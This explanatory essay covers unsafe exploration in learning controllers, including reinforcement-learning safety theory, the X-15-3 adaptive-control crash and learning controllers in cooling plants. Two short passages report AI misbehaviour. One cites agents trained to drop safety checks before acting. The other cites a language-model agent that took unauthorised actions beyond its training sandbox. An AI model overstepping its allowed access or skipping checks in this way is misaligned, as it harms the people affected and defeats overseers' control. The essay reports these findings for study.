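# Unsafe exploration: how controllers that keep learning can cause harm by testing limits, and how that harm is contained

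## Why learning by trial can do harm before the learner knows better

A controller is any device or program that repeatedly measures a system and adjusts it. A controller that learns while it runs will sometimes have to take an action whose result it cannot predict, and some of those actions do damage before the measurements show that they were bad. This problem, called unsafe exploration, arises wherever a learning controller acts on something that can break or suffer, such as an aircraft, a cooling plant or a patient. Control engineers, computer scientists and doctors have all developed ways of containing it.

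Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards that follow its own or recorded actions. For a boiler controller, the state is the condition of the system at a given moment, including water temperature, pressure and how much heat the building needs. The action is the fuel valve position the controller sets. The reward is a number that scores the result, such as heat delivered minus fuel burned. The policy is the rule that chooses an action for each state ("below 60 degrees, open the valve to position 7"), and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. Exploration means taking an action partly to find out what it does, when the data so far do not favour it.

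Later papers still cite the statement of this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper points out that common exploration rules either choose actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. Exploring this way loses some points in a video game, but a robot helicopter that does it may fly into the ground. Engineers can program a fixed override for the dangers they foresee, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low, but this works only while the list of possible failures is short and complete.

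Many learned controllers never explore in use because their engineers train them first and then freeze the policy, but others keep learning. This distinction is older than reinforcement learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. An ordinary controller keeps its parameters fixed. A frozen controller can also be dangerous, but the policy in use is the one that was tested.

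### Why a controller has to try things

Suppose the boiler controller has tried two valve positions once each. Position 4 scored 5 points. Position 6 scored only 4 because a cold wind was blowing that hour, though its long-run average is 8. A controller that always repeats its best-known action will now stay at position 4 permanently. Running it longer does not correct the mistake, because it collects no more data about position 6.

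The same thing happens in systems with smoothly varying controls. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the standard textbook case, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that running a near-optimal controller does not yield enough information to find the optimal one. Good control keeps the system steady, so the resulting data contain little information about how it would respond to a push.

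The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict between learning about a system and controlling it in 1960, under the name dual control. As Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise it, the best control action for an uncertain system has a probing part, which improves the controller's knowledge of the system, and a cautious part, which keeps the system stable. The two have to be balanced, because a controller that probes too much controls poorly and one that is too cautious learns poorly. An optimal balance exists in principle, but computing it is intractable in general, so practical designs use approximations. The crudest is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

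### What a little random trying costs

In an invented example, a boiler controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. In 2% of its decisions, it picks one of ten valve positions at random instead of following its policy. Two of the ten are dangerous. The expected number of dangerous actions is 288 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 1.15 a day, and the first occurs on average about 21 hours after the controller is switched on. Dangerous actions then continue at the same rate, because the random picks don't take into account the results of earlier ones.

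Lowering the share of random actions to 0.1% cuts both the harm and the speed of learning to one-twentieth. The controller then takes a dangerous action about once in seventeen days, but it tries each valve position at random only once in five weeks, instead of once every 42 hours. To get fewer dangerous trials per useful trial, it needs some information about which positions are dangerous from a source other than its own random trials.

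Adding a penalty for danger to the reward, such as subtracting 1,000 points whenever the pressure passes its limit, does not prevent the first accident, because the controller can learn from the penalty only after the pressure has passed the limit. One accident is seldom enough, because a position that is dangerous under high load may be fine under low load, and the controller can learn the difference only from more accidents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent that had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield (a check that blocks unsafe actions before they happen), the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety limit throughout training.

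Maximising average reward can also teach a learner to accept rare but serious harm. Suppose a shortcut gains one point each time but loses 500 once in a thousand times. It gains half a point on average, so a learner that maximises the average will take it every time. *TAP* (2026) shows something like this in AI agents that could either check before acting on a request or go straight ahead. Going ahead was quicker, and it was harmless except in a risky situation that came up in around 10% of episodes. The untrained agents sometimes checked. Training on average reward gradually removed the checks, and on one of the benchmarks the agents ended up violating the constraint in almost every risky episode, whichever of three underlying models they used. A large enough penalty would make going ahead worse on average, but whoever sets it needs a fair idea of how rare and how bad the harm is before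 much of it has happened.

### Training somewhere else, and distribution shift

For many systems, the right solution is to do all the trial and error in a simulator. In a driving task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard method that trained directly in the environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, before it reached the top score. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator spent no training steps on the grass. For software agents that can change things on live websites, *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats training on a sandboxed copy of the site as compulsory. Sandboxes can fail to contain an agent, however. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the ROME agent model, reports that a language-model agent took unauthorised and unrequested actions during training that went beyond its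 intended sandbox.

Training elsewhere can also cause distribution shift, where a policy is used in different conditions from those it was trained in. The simulator may have the friction slightly wrong, or the boiler may age. Offline learning, which uses only recorded data, has the same problem once its policy departs from what the records cover. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that is trained on clean recordings and does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Such confidence is worrying because a controller that cannot detect unfamiliar conditions has no signal to slow down or hand over control.

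The size of the shift from simulation to reality varies widely. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found only seven that paired results in simulation with results on a physical system. Success rates on the physical system ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. No study reported a surgical robot carrying out a learned policy autonomously in a living person.

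A controller that keeps learning in use can adjust when conditions change, but its experiments then happen on the real system. Freezing its policy prevents new experiments but also stops it from adjusting. How serious the risk from experimenting is depends largely on whether the system can recover from a bad experiment.

### Mistakes with no way back

A boiler can make up for a week of wasted fuel over the following year, but it can't recover from bursting. Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning cover only recoverable mistakes, because they work by letting the learner try everything and spreading the early losses over a long future. They rest on an assumption called ergodicity, which means that some policy can get from any state to any other.

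Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems break this assumption, and they defined safety by the ability to return. Their definition uses a home state and a chosen safety level δ, such as 0.98. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the learner at a random or preset time, some return policy gets it home with probability at least δ. For a helicopter, this means landing safely with probability at least δ when the experiment ends.

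The probability covers the learner's uncertainty about the world as well as chance, which makes the definition stricter than it looks. For example, a step may lead to a place whose exit is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another. A way back exists in both worlds, but the learner does not know which it is, so the step is unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that does well enough across all the worlds the learner considers possible. They also show that safety is a property of whole policies, not single states, since a state may be harmless on one visit but ruinous if the learner keeps coming back. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute but rules out some safe policies.

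One experiment compared an ordinary explorer with a safe one on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of two kilometres by one. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter places it couldn't get out of. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 time steps it reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. In this terrain, the safe explorer learned more than the ordinary one at all three levels, and it learned most at the lowest. At a level of 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

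A level of 0.98 applies to a single outing. If a machine makes fifty independent outings and only just meets the level each time, it has about a 36% chance of returning from all of them. The definition also doesn't cover what happens during the outing. A drug controller might bring a patient's blood pressure back to where it started after causing a stroke. For medical uses, either the state has to include the injury or a separate measure of harm has to count it.

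### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

A learner may not know which actions are irreversible before it tries them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a small example called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No learning rule can guarantee a good outcome in this case.

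In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a much more general result. Their agent acts forever, without resets, and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those with traps and those whose rules change over time. The theorem makes two assumptions.

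- The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. Value here means expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The true environment contains no "heaven". No course of action brings the value ever closer to its maximum of 1.

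Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would bring the event about with at least some probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either eventually destroyed or ends up where no such opportunity for destruction keeps recurring, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

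The proof assumes that the agent is optimal in every computable environment. Suppose it tries some plan only ten times. There is a computable environment that behaves like the true one until the eleventh trial and gives maximum reward forever after. Without an eleventh trial, the agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it also abandons the plan in the second one and falls permanently short of the best value there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to any finite number of trials, so the agent must try every plan infinitely often, including the plan that destroys it with probability ε on each attempt. The chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which goes to zero as N grows.

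Under the first assumption, the agent is measured only against what is still possible from its current position, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if nothing better is available inside the trap. The result holds even with this lenient standard. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose gap from optimal performance shrinks only on average over time.

The theorem concerns an infinite future and gives no date, so an agent could still operate safely for a very long time. "Incapacitated" also covers some cases that an engineer would welcome, such as a fence around the cliff. Cohen and colleagues grant that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of self-destruction without also losing a great deal of ordinary ability. That seems right for a general-purpose robot and much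 less so for a boiler with a pressure valve.

Above all, the theorem covers only learners that rule out no possible world and aim to become optimal in all of them. A learner with prior knowledge need not do either. The boiler's designers can exclude the world in which a dangerous valve position gives excellent results on its eleventh trial. Even an agent that considers every computable world possible can fall outside the theorem if it gives some of them little weight. Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives nothing until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent starts with even odds that the date never comes. At first, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of about 0.59, so it is better than the certain 0.5. After a failed trial at step 100, the probability that the date never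 comes has risen to 102 in 103, and another trial is worth less than 0.5. An agent that maximises expected value therefore stops trying. It may miss something good, and it gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality, but Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

Prior knowledge can be wrong, and it doesn't protect against hazards the designers failed to list. An agent can also rely on someone else's knowledge. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that leaves all its exploring to a mentor; in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and consults the mentor less and less. Plaut and colleagues prove a related result for worlds with irreversible errors and infinitely many states, provided that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features describing a state grows. With ten features, halving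 the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps. The actual shortfall may shrink faster than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

### How strong a safety requirement is

People who call a learning controller safe may mean different things. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) separates three levels of safety, which apply to the boiler as follows. Here, cost means a count of dangerous actions, kept separate from the reward.

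| Requirement | What must hold | What the boiler controller may still do |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Expected total cost stays at or below a limit, say one dangerous action a day | Take ten dangerous actions on one day, if nine days pass without any |
| With high probability | Each decision respects the limit with probability at least p, say 0.999 | Break the limit on about one day in four |
| At every step | Every decision respects the limit | Nothing dangerous, as long as the model of the boiler is right |

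The figure of one day in four assumes that the day's 288 decisions are independent, so the probability that all of them are safe is 0.999^288, or about 0.75. A probability of 0.999 for a whole day would be a far stronger guarantee than 0.999 for each decision, but "safe with probability 0.999" could mean either.

The choice among the levels depends on the harm. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that may crash a limited number of times per run but must never crash into a pedestrian. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) assigns strict limits to cases where a single violation is catastrophic and softer ones to cases where the system can recover. Strict limits require an accurate model and make the controller conservative. Constrained learning, which seeks high reward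 while keeping a cost under a limit, most often uses the average form.

When the requirement applies also matters, because a limit on only the finished policy allows any amount of harm during training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take the stricter view that poor performance during learning is tolerable but safety has to hold in every training episode. Their own guarantee combines two of the levels, since with high probability it keeps the expected cost of each episode within a budget.

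### How many trials show that something is safe

A long run without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in those 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

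The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to calculate that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about sixteen such problems in a group of that size even without the drug, so they added comparison groups.

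For the boiler, 3,000 decisions take ten and a half days. But at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an accident would still happen every three or four days on average. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take three million decisions without a failure, or more than 28 years. The trials also carry real risk, because if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 decisions will produce three accidents on average.

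The rule also assumes that all the trials test the same thing. This may be roughly true for a frozen policy in steady conditions, but a controller that keeps learning replaces its policy as it goes. The old policy's record counts for the new one only if there is a separate reason to think the new one is no more dangerous. If the boiler controller updates its policy every night, the policy in use never has more than one day's record. Even after a day of 288 decisions without a failure, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 100.

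## The X-15 flight controller that worked at the edge of instability

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, its rocket took it as high as 354,200 feet (108 kilometres), where there is almost no air, and it glided back to land. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that kept raising its own settings until the aircraft was on the verge of instability. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3 broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The accident became a standard warning about adaptive controllers, but engineers disagree about whether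 the adaptation caused it.

### Gain and limit cycles

A feedback controller measures an error and corrects it in proportion to its size. The gain is the size of the correction per unit of error. In an invented example, an aircraft's nose is 10 degrees too high, and once a second the controller corrects it by the gain times the error. With a gain of 0.5, the error goes from 10 to 5 to 2.5. With a gain of 1.5, the nose overshoots but still settles, as the error goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5. With a gain of 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, and each swing is larger than the last. The boundary between settling and growing swings is called the critical gain. In this example it is 2, and at that gain the error alternates between 10 and −10 indefinitely.

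In practice the swings can't grow forever, because the tail can turn the nose only so far with each correction. Suppose the limit is 15 degrees. With a gain of 2.5, an error of 1 degree still grows, but once it reaches about 7.5 degrees, every correction hits the limit and the nose keeps swinging about 7.5 degrees either way. A self-sustaining oscillation of steady size like this is called a limit cycle. An actuator (the device that moves the control surface) is saturated when the controller commands it to move the surface farther or faster than it can. A limit on speed is especially troublesome because the surface arrives late, and a late correction can push the aircraft further in the direction it is already swinging.

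The critical gain also depends on the air. If thinner air halves the effect of a tail movement, the critical gain in the example doubles to 4. On the X-15, dynamic pressure, which determines how hard the air pushes on the control surfaces, varied from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A gain high enough for the top of the flight could be far too high lower down. The conventional solution is to work out suitable gains in advance and switch between them using measurements of airspeed and altitude. This requires good measurements and good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the MH-96 was an attempt to do without both.

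### How the MH-96 set its gain

The controller had a separate loop for each axis of rotation. In pitch (nose up or down) and roll, it worked as follows.

1. The pilot moved the stick, and a simple electronic model converted the movement into a desired rate of rotation. The model approached the commanded rate smoothly, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
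2. A gyroscope measured the actual rate, and the controller subtracted it from the desired one.
3. The controller multiplied the difference by the gain and sent the result to a servo, which drove the hydraulic actuators of the tail.
4. A filter picked out the part of the servo signal at the frequency where the loop would start to oscillate if the gain was too high.
5. A device called the gain changer compared the size of this oscillation with a preset level. It raised the gain when the oscillation was smaller than the level and lowered it when the oscillation was larger.

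Dydek (2007) reconstructed the last two steps as a formula in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*: y = |filtered signal| − k, where k is the preset level. The gain rises while y is negative and falls while y is positive. Fixed bounds keep the gain within a range and let it fall faster than it rises, so that the controller moves away from instability quickly and returns toward it slowly.

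The MH-96 therefore had to reach the limit to find it, since only an actual oscillation could show that the gain was high enough. In this narrow sense it explored throughout every flight, but it did not learn a policy. It adjusted one gain per axis by a rule its engineers had fixed. It kept no record of which gain had suited which conditions, so it had to find the limit again each time the air changed.

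This method works only if the oscillation appears whenever the gain is too high and nothing else looks like that oscillation. On the X-15-3, each of these conditions failed at least once.

### What 65 flights showed

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights that used the MH-96. The adaptive system helped most during re-entry, when the aircraft returned to thicker air and conditions changed fastest. Because its gain was higher in thin air, it damped out most of the aircraft's swings before the air forces built up. The fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s usually did not, and pilots who tried to damp the swings by hand could easily make them worse because the frequency was changing rapidly. In a simulator, the adaptive system also kept the aircraft controllable after changes to the aerodynamics that made it impossible to control without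 the system.

In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh of NASA's Flight Research Center report that pilots rated adaptive and fixed-gain systems similarly except where dynamic pressure was low. The fixed-gain system's damping varied while the adaptive system's did not, but both were good enough that the pilots could not feel the difference. Thompson and Welsh doubted that operational aircraft needed an adaptive system.

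The records also show that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise, airframe vibration and the pilot's stick movements all contain some signal at the frequency the filter let through, so the gain changer responded as if the loop were oscillating and lowered the gain. This was usually harmless, since the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain.

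Gains above the critical value were more dangerous, and NASA found that one cause was slack in the mechanical linkage. At the top of a flight the gain went to its maximum because the tail had almost no effect. On the way down the tail became effective again, so the gain should have fallen. But small signals took up the slack without moving the tail, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed high. When a larger disturbance took up all the slack, the loop suddenly had far too much gain. In ground tests this shook the pilot's controls. The engineers slowed the servos to match the tail surfaces, which were limited to 26 degrees per second, and made the gain changer cut the gain faster.

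Even after these changes, a large command at high gain could still require the surfaces to move faster than they could. The X-15 was especially vulnerable because the same two tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, moving together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll. On two flights before the fatal one, the pitch loop used up all the available movement and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In one of these incidents, the pilot had made only a modest pitch command together with some roll, but the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value.

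Shortly before the MH-96 first flew, another X-15's tail began to vibrate at its natural frequency during a flight. The MH-96's much higher gains would have made this vibration worse, so its engineers added a deep notch filter, which removes signals around one frequency. But the filter delayed the signals it let through, and the delay caused limit cycles. The engineers compromised on a less effective filter and a lower range of gains, a decision that matters for the later dispute.

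### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the B-52 released the X-15-3 at 10:30:07 and that the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc at 10:31:07, at about 90,000 feet. The electrical disturbance lasted until 10:33:53. Nobody had required the experimenters to test the equipment under flight conditions, because NASA did not class it as critical to the flight.

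The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down, which had an unintended effect on the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. The MH-96 armed these rockets when its average gain reached the 90% level and disarmed them at 60%, since a high gain normally meant thin air. Thompson and Welsh describe how the false low gains kept these automatic rockets off for most of the time above the atmosphere. No light or dial showed Adams that they were off. By chance, they had usually just come back on when the flight plan called for a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

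Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings for an experiment and went beyond the planned angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. The aircraft peaked at about 261,000 feet at around 10:32:51. At 10:33:05 Adams switched to a second stick that fired a separate set of rockets directly. The main attitude instrument had two display modes, and Adams apparently mistook which one it was in, because his corrections turned the nose further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. At 10:33:25 the ground controller told him he was a little high but in good shape. By the time the aircraft fell to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways.

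At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. His large control movements and the fast rotation hid the signals that normally brought the gains down, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, at roughly 120,000 feet, and went into an inverted dive. The air was thickening quickly, so the gains should have been falling.

At 10:34:37 the pitch loop entered a limit cycle. The tail surfaces moved back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, so each full cycle took about a second and a half. Meanwhile, Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll. The swings grew until the forces exceeded what the structure could bear, and at 10:34:54 the aircraft started to break up.

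### Whether the adaptation caused the crash

The crash is usually taken to show that an adaptive controller with no proof of stability will eventually make a system unstable, but the evidence supports some parts of this account better than others. Dydek's thesis gives the usual account, presenting the crash as a disastrous result of early controllers with unproven stability.

NASA blamed the measurement that the gain changer relied on. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and masked the small, faster oscillation that the gain changer was meant to detect. It therefore kept raising the gain, and once the loop became unstable, the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their speed limit. Thompson and Welsh add that the adaptive concept was not solely responsible. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented this failure, and an all-electric stick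 might have too. They nevertheless write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it should have worked despite such compromises. The MH-96 could not distinguish between having no oscillation and failing to detect one, so it raised the gain in both cases. If Thompson and Welsh are right, a controller that finds a limit by testing it needs a way to detect when its test has stopped working.

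Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, ask whether a modern adaptive controller would have coped. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), describes a simulation that tests this. They represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. With a reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off heading, left its planned path near the highest point and went into a spin, whereas with the modern controller it completed the flight. The modern controller starts from fixed gains calculated for ten points along the planned path. It adds an adaptive part that tries to restore normal behaviour after a fault, and it ignores the portion of the error caused only by an actuator reaching its limit.

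Dydek and colleagues conclude that with today's controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their simulation is too different from the accident to support this. It modeled the sudden loss of most of one tail surface, but the real fault was electrical noise that disturbed the gains and the rockets. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did and broke up afterwards. The 2008 paper limits the tail surfaces to 30 degrees either way but mentions no limit on how fast they move. Dydek's thesis, which uses the same kind of model, also leaves out the notch filter, because the simulated airframe cannot bend. The results are good evidence that the newer design handles a damaged control surface better than the MH-96 did, but we can learn little from them about the last seventeen seconds of the flight.

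*Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65-97 Divergent Limit-Cycle Oscillation*, published in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017, contradicts the usual lesson most directly. In it, Orr and Dennehy find that the adaptation was not a causal factor. They blame structural filters, of the kind added to stop the tail vibrating, whose designers had not taken the actuators' speed limit into account. This is plausible because the delay added by the MH-96's notch filter had already caused limit cycles, and a surface moving at its top speed adds more delay. If Orr and Dennehy are right, a controller with a fixed gain and the same filters could have failed in the same way. The remaining lesson would then be that, for any controller, adaptive or not, a stability calculation that assumes the actuators can keep up is of little use once they can't.

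Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he changed to the second stick, as procedure required. Switching it off would have removed the filters and the whole feedback loop along with the adaptive gain changer, so this conclusion doesn't show which part was at fault. Manual control was available as a fallback policy, but it depended on an overloaded pilot remembering to select it. Barshi and colleagues also judge that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

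All of this concerns the final oscillation, but in Thompson and Welsh's reconstruction the gain changer had also contributed to the earlier spin, whoever is right about the filters. It lowered the gains in response to electrical noise, and the low gains switched off the rockets that would have held the aircraft's heading. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss of control to electrical, flight control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. The adaptation probably did contribute to the accident, but its clearest contribution came from using the gain to judge how thin the air was, and testing the limit of stability had little to do with it.

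### Adaptive control after the X-15

From the 1970s, control theorists concentrated on adaptive rules that they could prove stable. A typical proof finds a quantity, similar to the energy of a swinging pendulum, that never grows under the adaptive rule. Such proofs hold only for systems that match their assumptions, as Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). They took a controller whose proof assumed a very simple system that is stable at any feedback gain, however high, and added some fast, well-damped behaviour that engineers routinely leave out of their models. The altered system is unstable at any feedback gain above about 17, and either a command signal at the wrong frequency or a small persistent disturbance could drive the adaptive gain past that point. Later designs put bounds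 on the adapted parameters and account for more of what can go wrong. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) gives a stability guarantee for actuators with a hard limit on their speed, whereas earlier work by the same researchers had let the speed exceed its limit. The proofs still do not fully cover real aircraft. In Dydek's thesis, the modern controller is provably stable for any partial loss of a control surface when the aircraft model is linear, but it fails in simulations of the full nonlinear aircraft if the loss is severe enough.

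Some engineers have also limited adaptation to a smaller role. NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a conventional controller with preset gains, and an adaptive component scales those gains up or down to help in extreme conditions. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes a flight test of this component on a fighter aircraft, where it had to suppress an oscillation of the airframe.

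## Data centre cooling: learning on a running plant

Data centres turn almost all their electricity into heat, which a cooling plant has to remove continuously. Several groups have let learning controllers run such plants while the servers were working, and have reported no equipment damage in their published trials. Unlike the MH-96, a cooling controller can learn from small changes made well within safe limits, because even a small change in airflow shows up in the temperature readings.

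Racks of servers usually stand between cold aisles and hot aisles. The servers draw in air from the cold aisle and blow it out into the hot one. Air handling units blow the hot air across coils of chilled water and return it to the cold aisle, while the warmed water goes back to chillers and cooling towers. Each unit has two controls, the fan speed and how far the water valve is open. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so running a fan 10% slower saves about 27% of its power.

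The main constraint is the temperature of the air entering the servers. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits at one site as 18 to 27°C. Conventionally, each air handling unit has its own PID controller, which corrects an error according to its size, accumulated total and rate of change. Engineers tune these controllers by hand, to cautious settings. Because the controllers act independently, one unit may run at full power while its neighbour does little. This leaves room for a learning controller to do better, and the old controllers remain available as a fallback policy.

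### Three hours of random changes

In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, described an experiment on a large Google server floor with dozens of air handling units. They had records from the PID controllers, but those controllers had kept the floor so steady that the records showed little about the effect of each fan and valve. The researchers therefore varied the controls at random, using this rule for each fan and valve at every 30-second step:

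next setting = max(u_min, min(u_max, current setting + v))

Here v is a random number between −Δ and Δ, so Δ is the largest change allowed in one step, and u_min and u_max are the ends of the safe range. If a fan may run between 40% and 70% and is at 69%, a random increase of 2.5 percentage points takes it only to 70%. Lazic and colleagues chose the ranges using past operating data. For a plant with no such data, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They limited the step size because large, sudden changes can wear out the hardware.

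These rules limit the settings, not the temperatures, so they don't guarantee safety. Every fan and valve could drift to its lowest setting at once, but this is very unlikely because dozens of units move independently, and their changes mostly cancel out across the floor.

The exploration lasted three hours, or 360 steps. Lazic and colleagues used the data to fit a linear model, which predicts each sensor's next reading as a weighted sum of recent nearby readings and settings, the servers' power use, and the temperature of the incoming water. A linear approximation was good enough within the narrow range they used, although the true physics is nonlinear. They also assumed that each sensor depends only on nearby units and that similar parts of the floor behave alike. These assumptions greatly reduced the number of weights to learn, which helps explain why three hours was enough.

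The controller then used the model to plan. Every 30 seconds it searched, within the same ranges and step limits, for a sequence of settings that would keep temperatures and pressures near their targets while using little fan power and water. It carried out only the first step, then made a new plan from the next measurements, so an error in the model had little time to build up.

The researchers tested whether the random changes had been worthwhile by running the floor for about a day with each of three models. The first was trained on the three hours of random exploration, and the second on a week of PID records, 56 times as much data. The third was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action with the best predicted result. When conditions were close to target, the average costs were 110, 118 and 140 in the paper's units. The third model also did worst when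 the researchers compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads. The advantage of random exploration over the PID records is less certain. Over all periods, those two models' costs were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6), though the PID model also strayed further from its targets.

### Daily learning in two commercial plants

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) took on the harder task of running a controller that kept exploring for months. One site was a university chiller plant, and the other served a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Neither was a data centre, but the team adapted their algorithm from one that Google used in its data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's earlier system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it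 may have been a form of predictive control, but the safety problem is much the same either way.

Every five minutes, the controller generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected 59 fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measured quantities, such as water temperatures. The controller discarded combinations predicted to break a limit on those quantities. It usually chose the best of the rest, but 5% of the time it picked one whose predicted result was promising but uncertain. It therefore explored about 14 times a day, more than twice as often as the boiler controller in the earlier example, but that controller chose its actions blindly.

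Before each action, the controller checked the average of the ten networks' predictions plus one standard deviation against the limit. This was a modest margin, because even if the standard deviation captured all the uncertainty and the errors followed a normal distribution, an action that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six. Luo and colleagues considered a small amount of violation acceptable and a guarantee impossible. In the live tests, the controller kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional one did.

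The limits were difficult to write down. Building managers could tell when a situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to express every rule as a formula. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permitted action. Others forbade things the conventional controller did routinely, so the engineers had to relax them. A rule against switching chillers on or off more than once in two hours required predictions so far ahead that the engineers stopped using the learned model to set the number of chillers and used handwritten rules instead.

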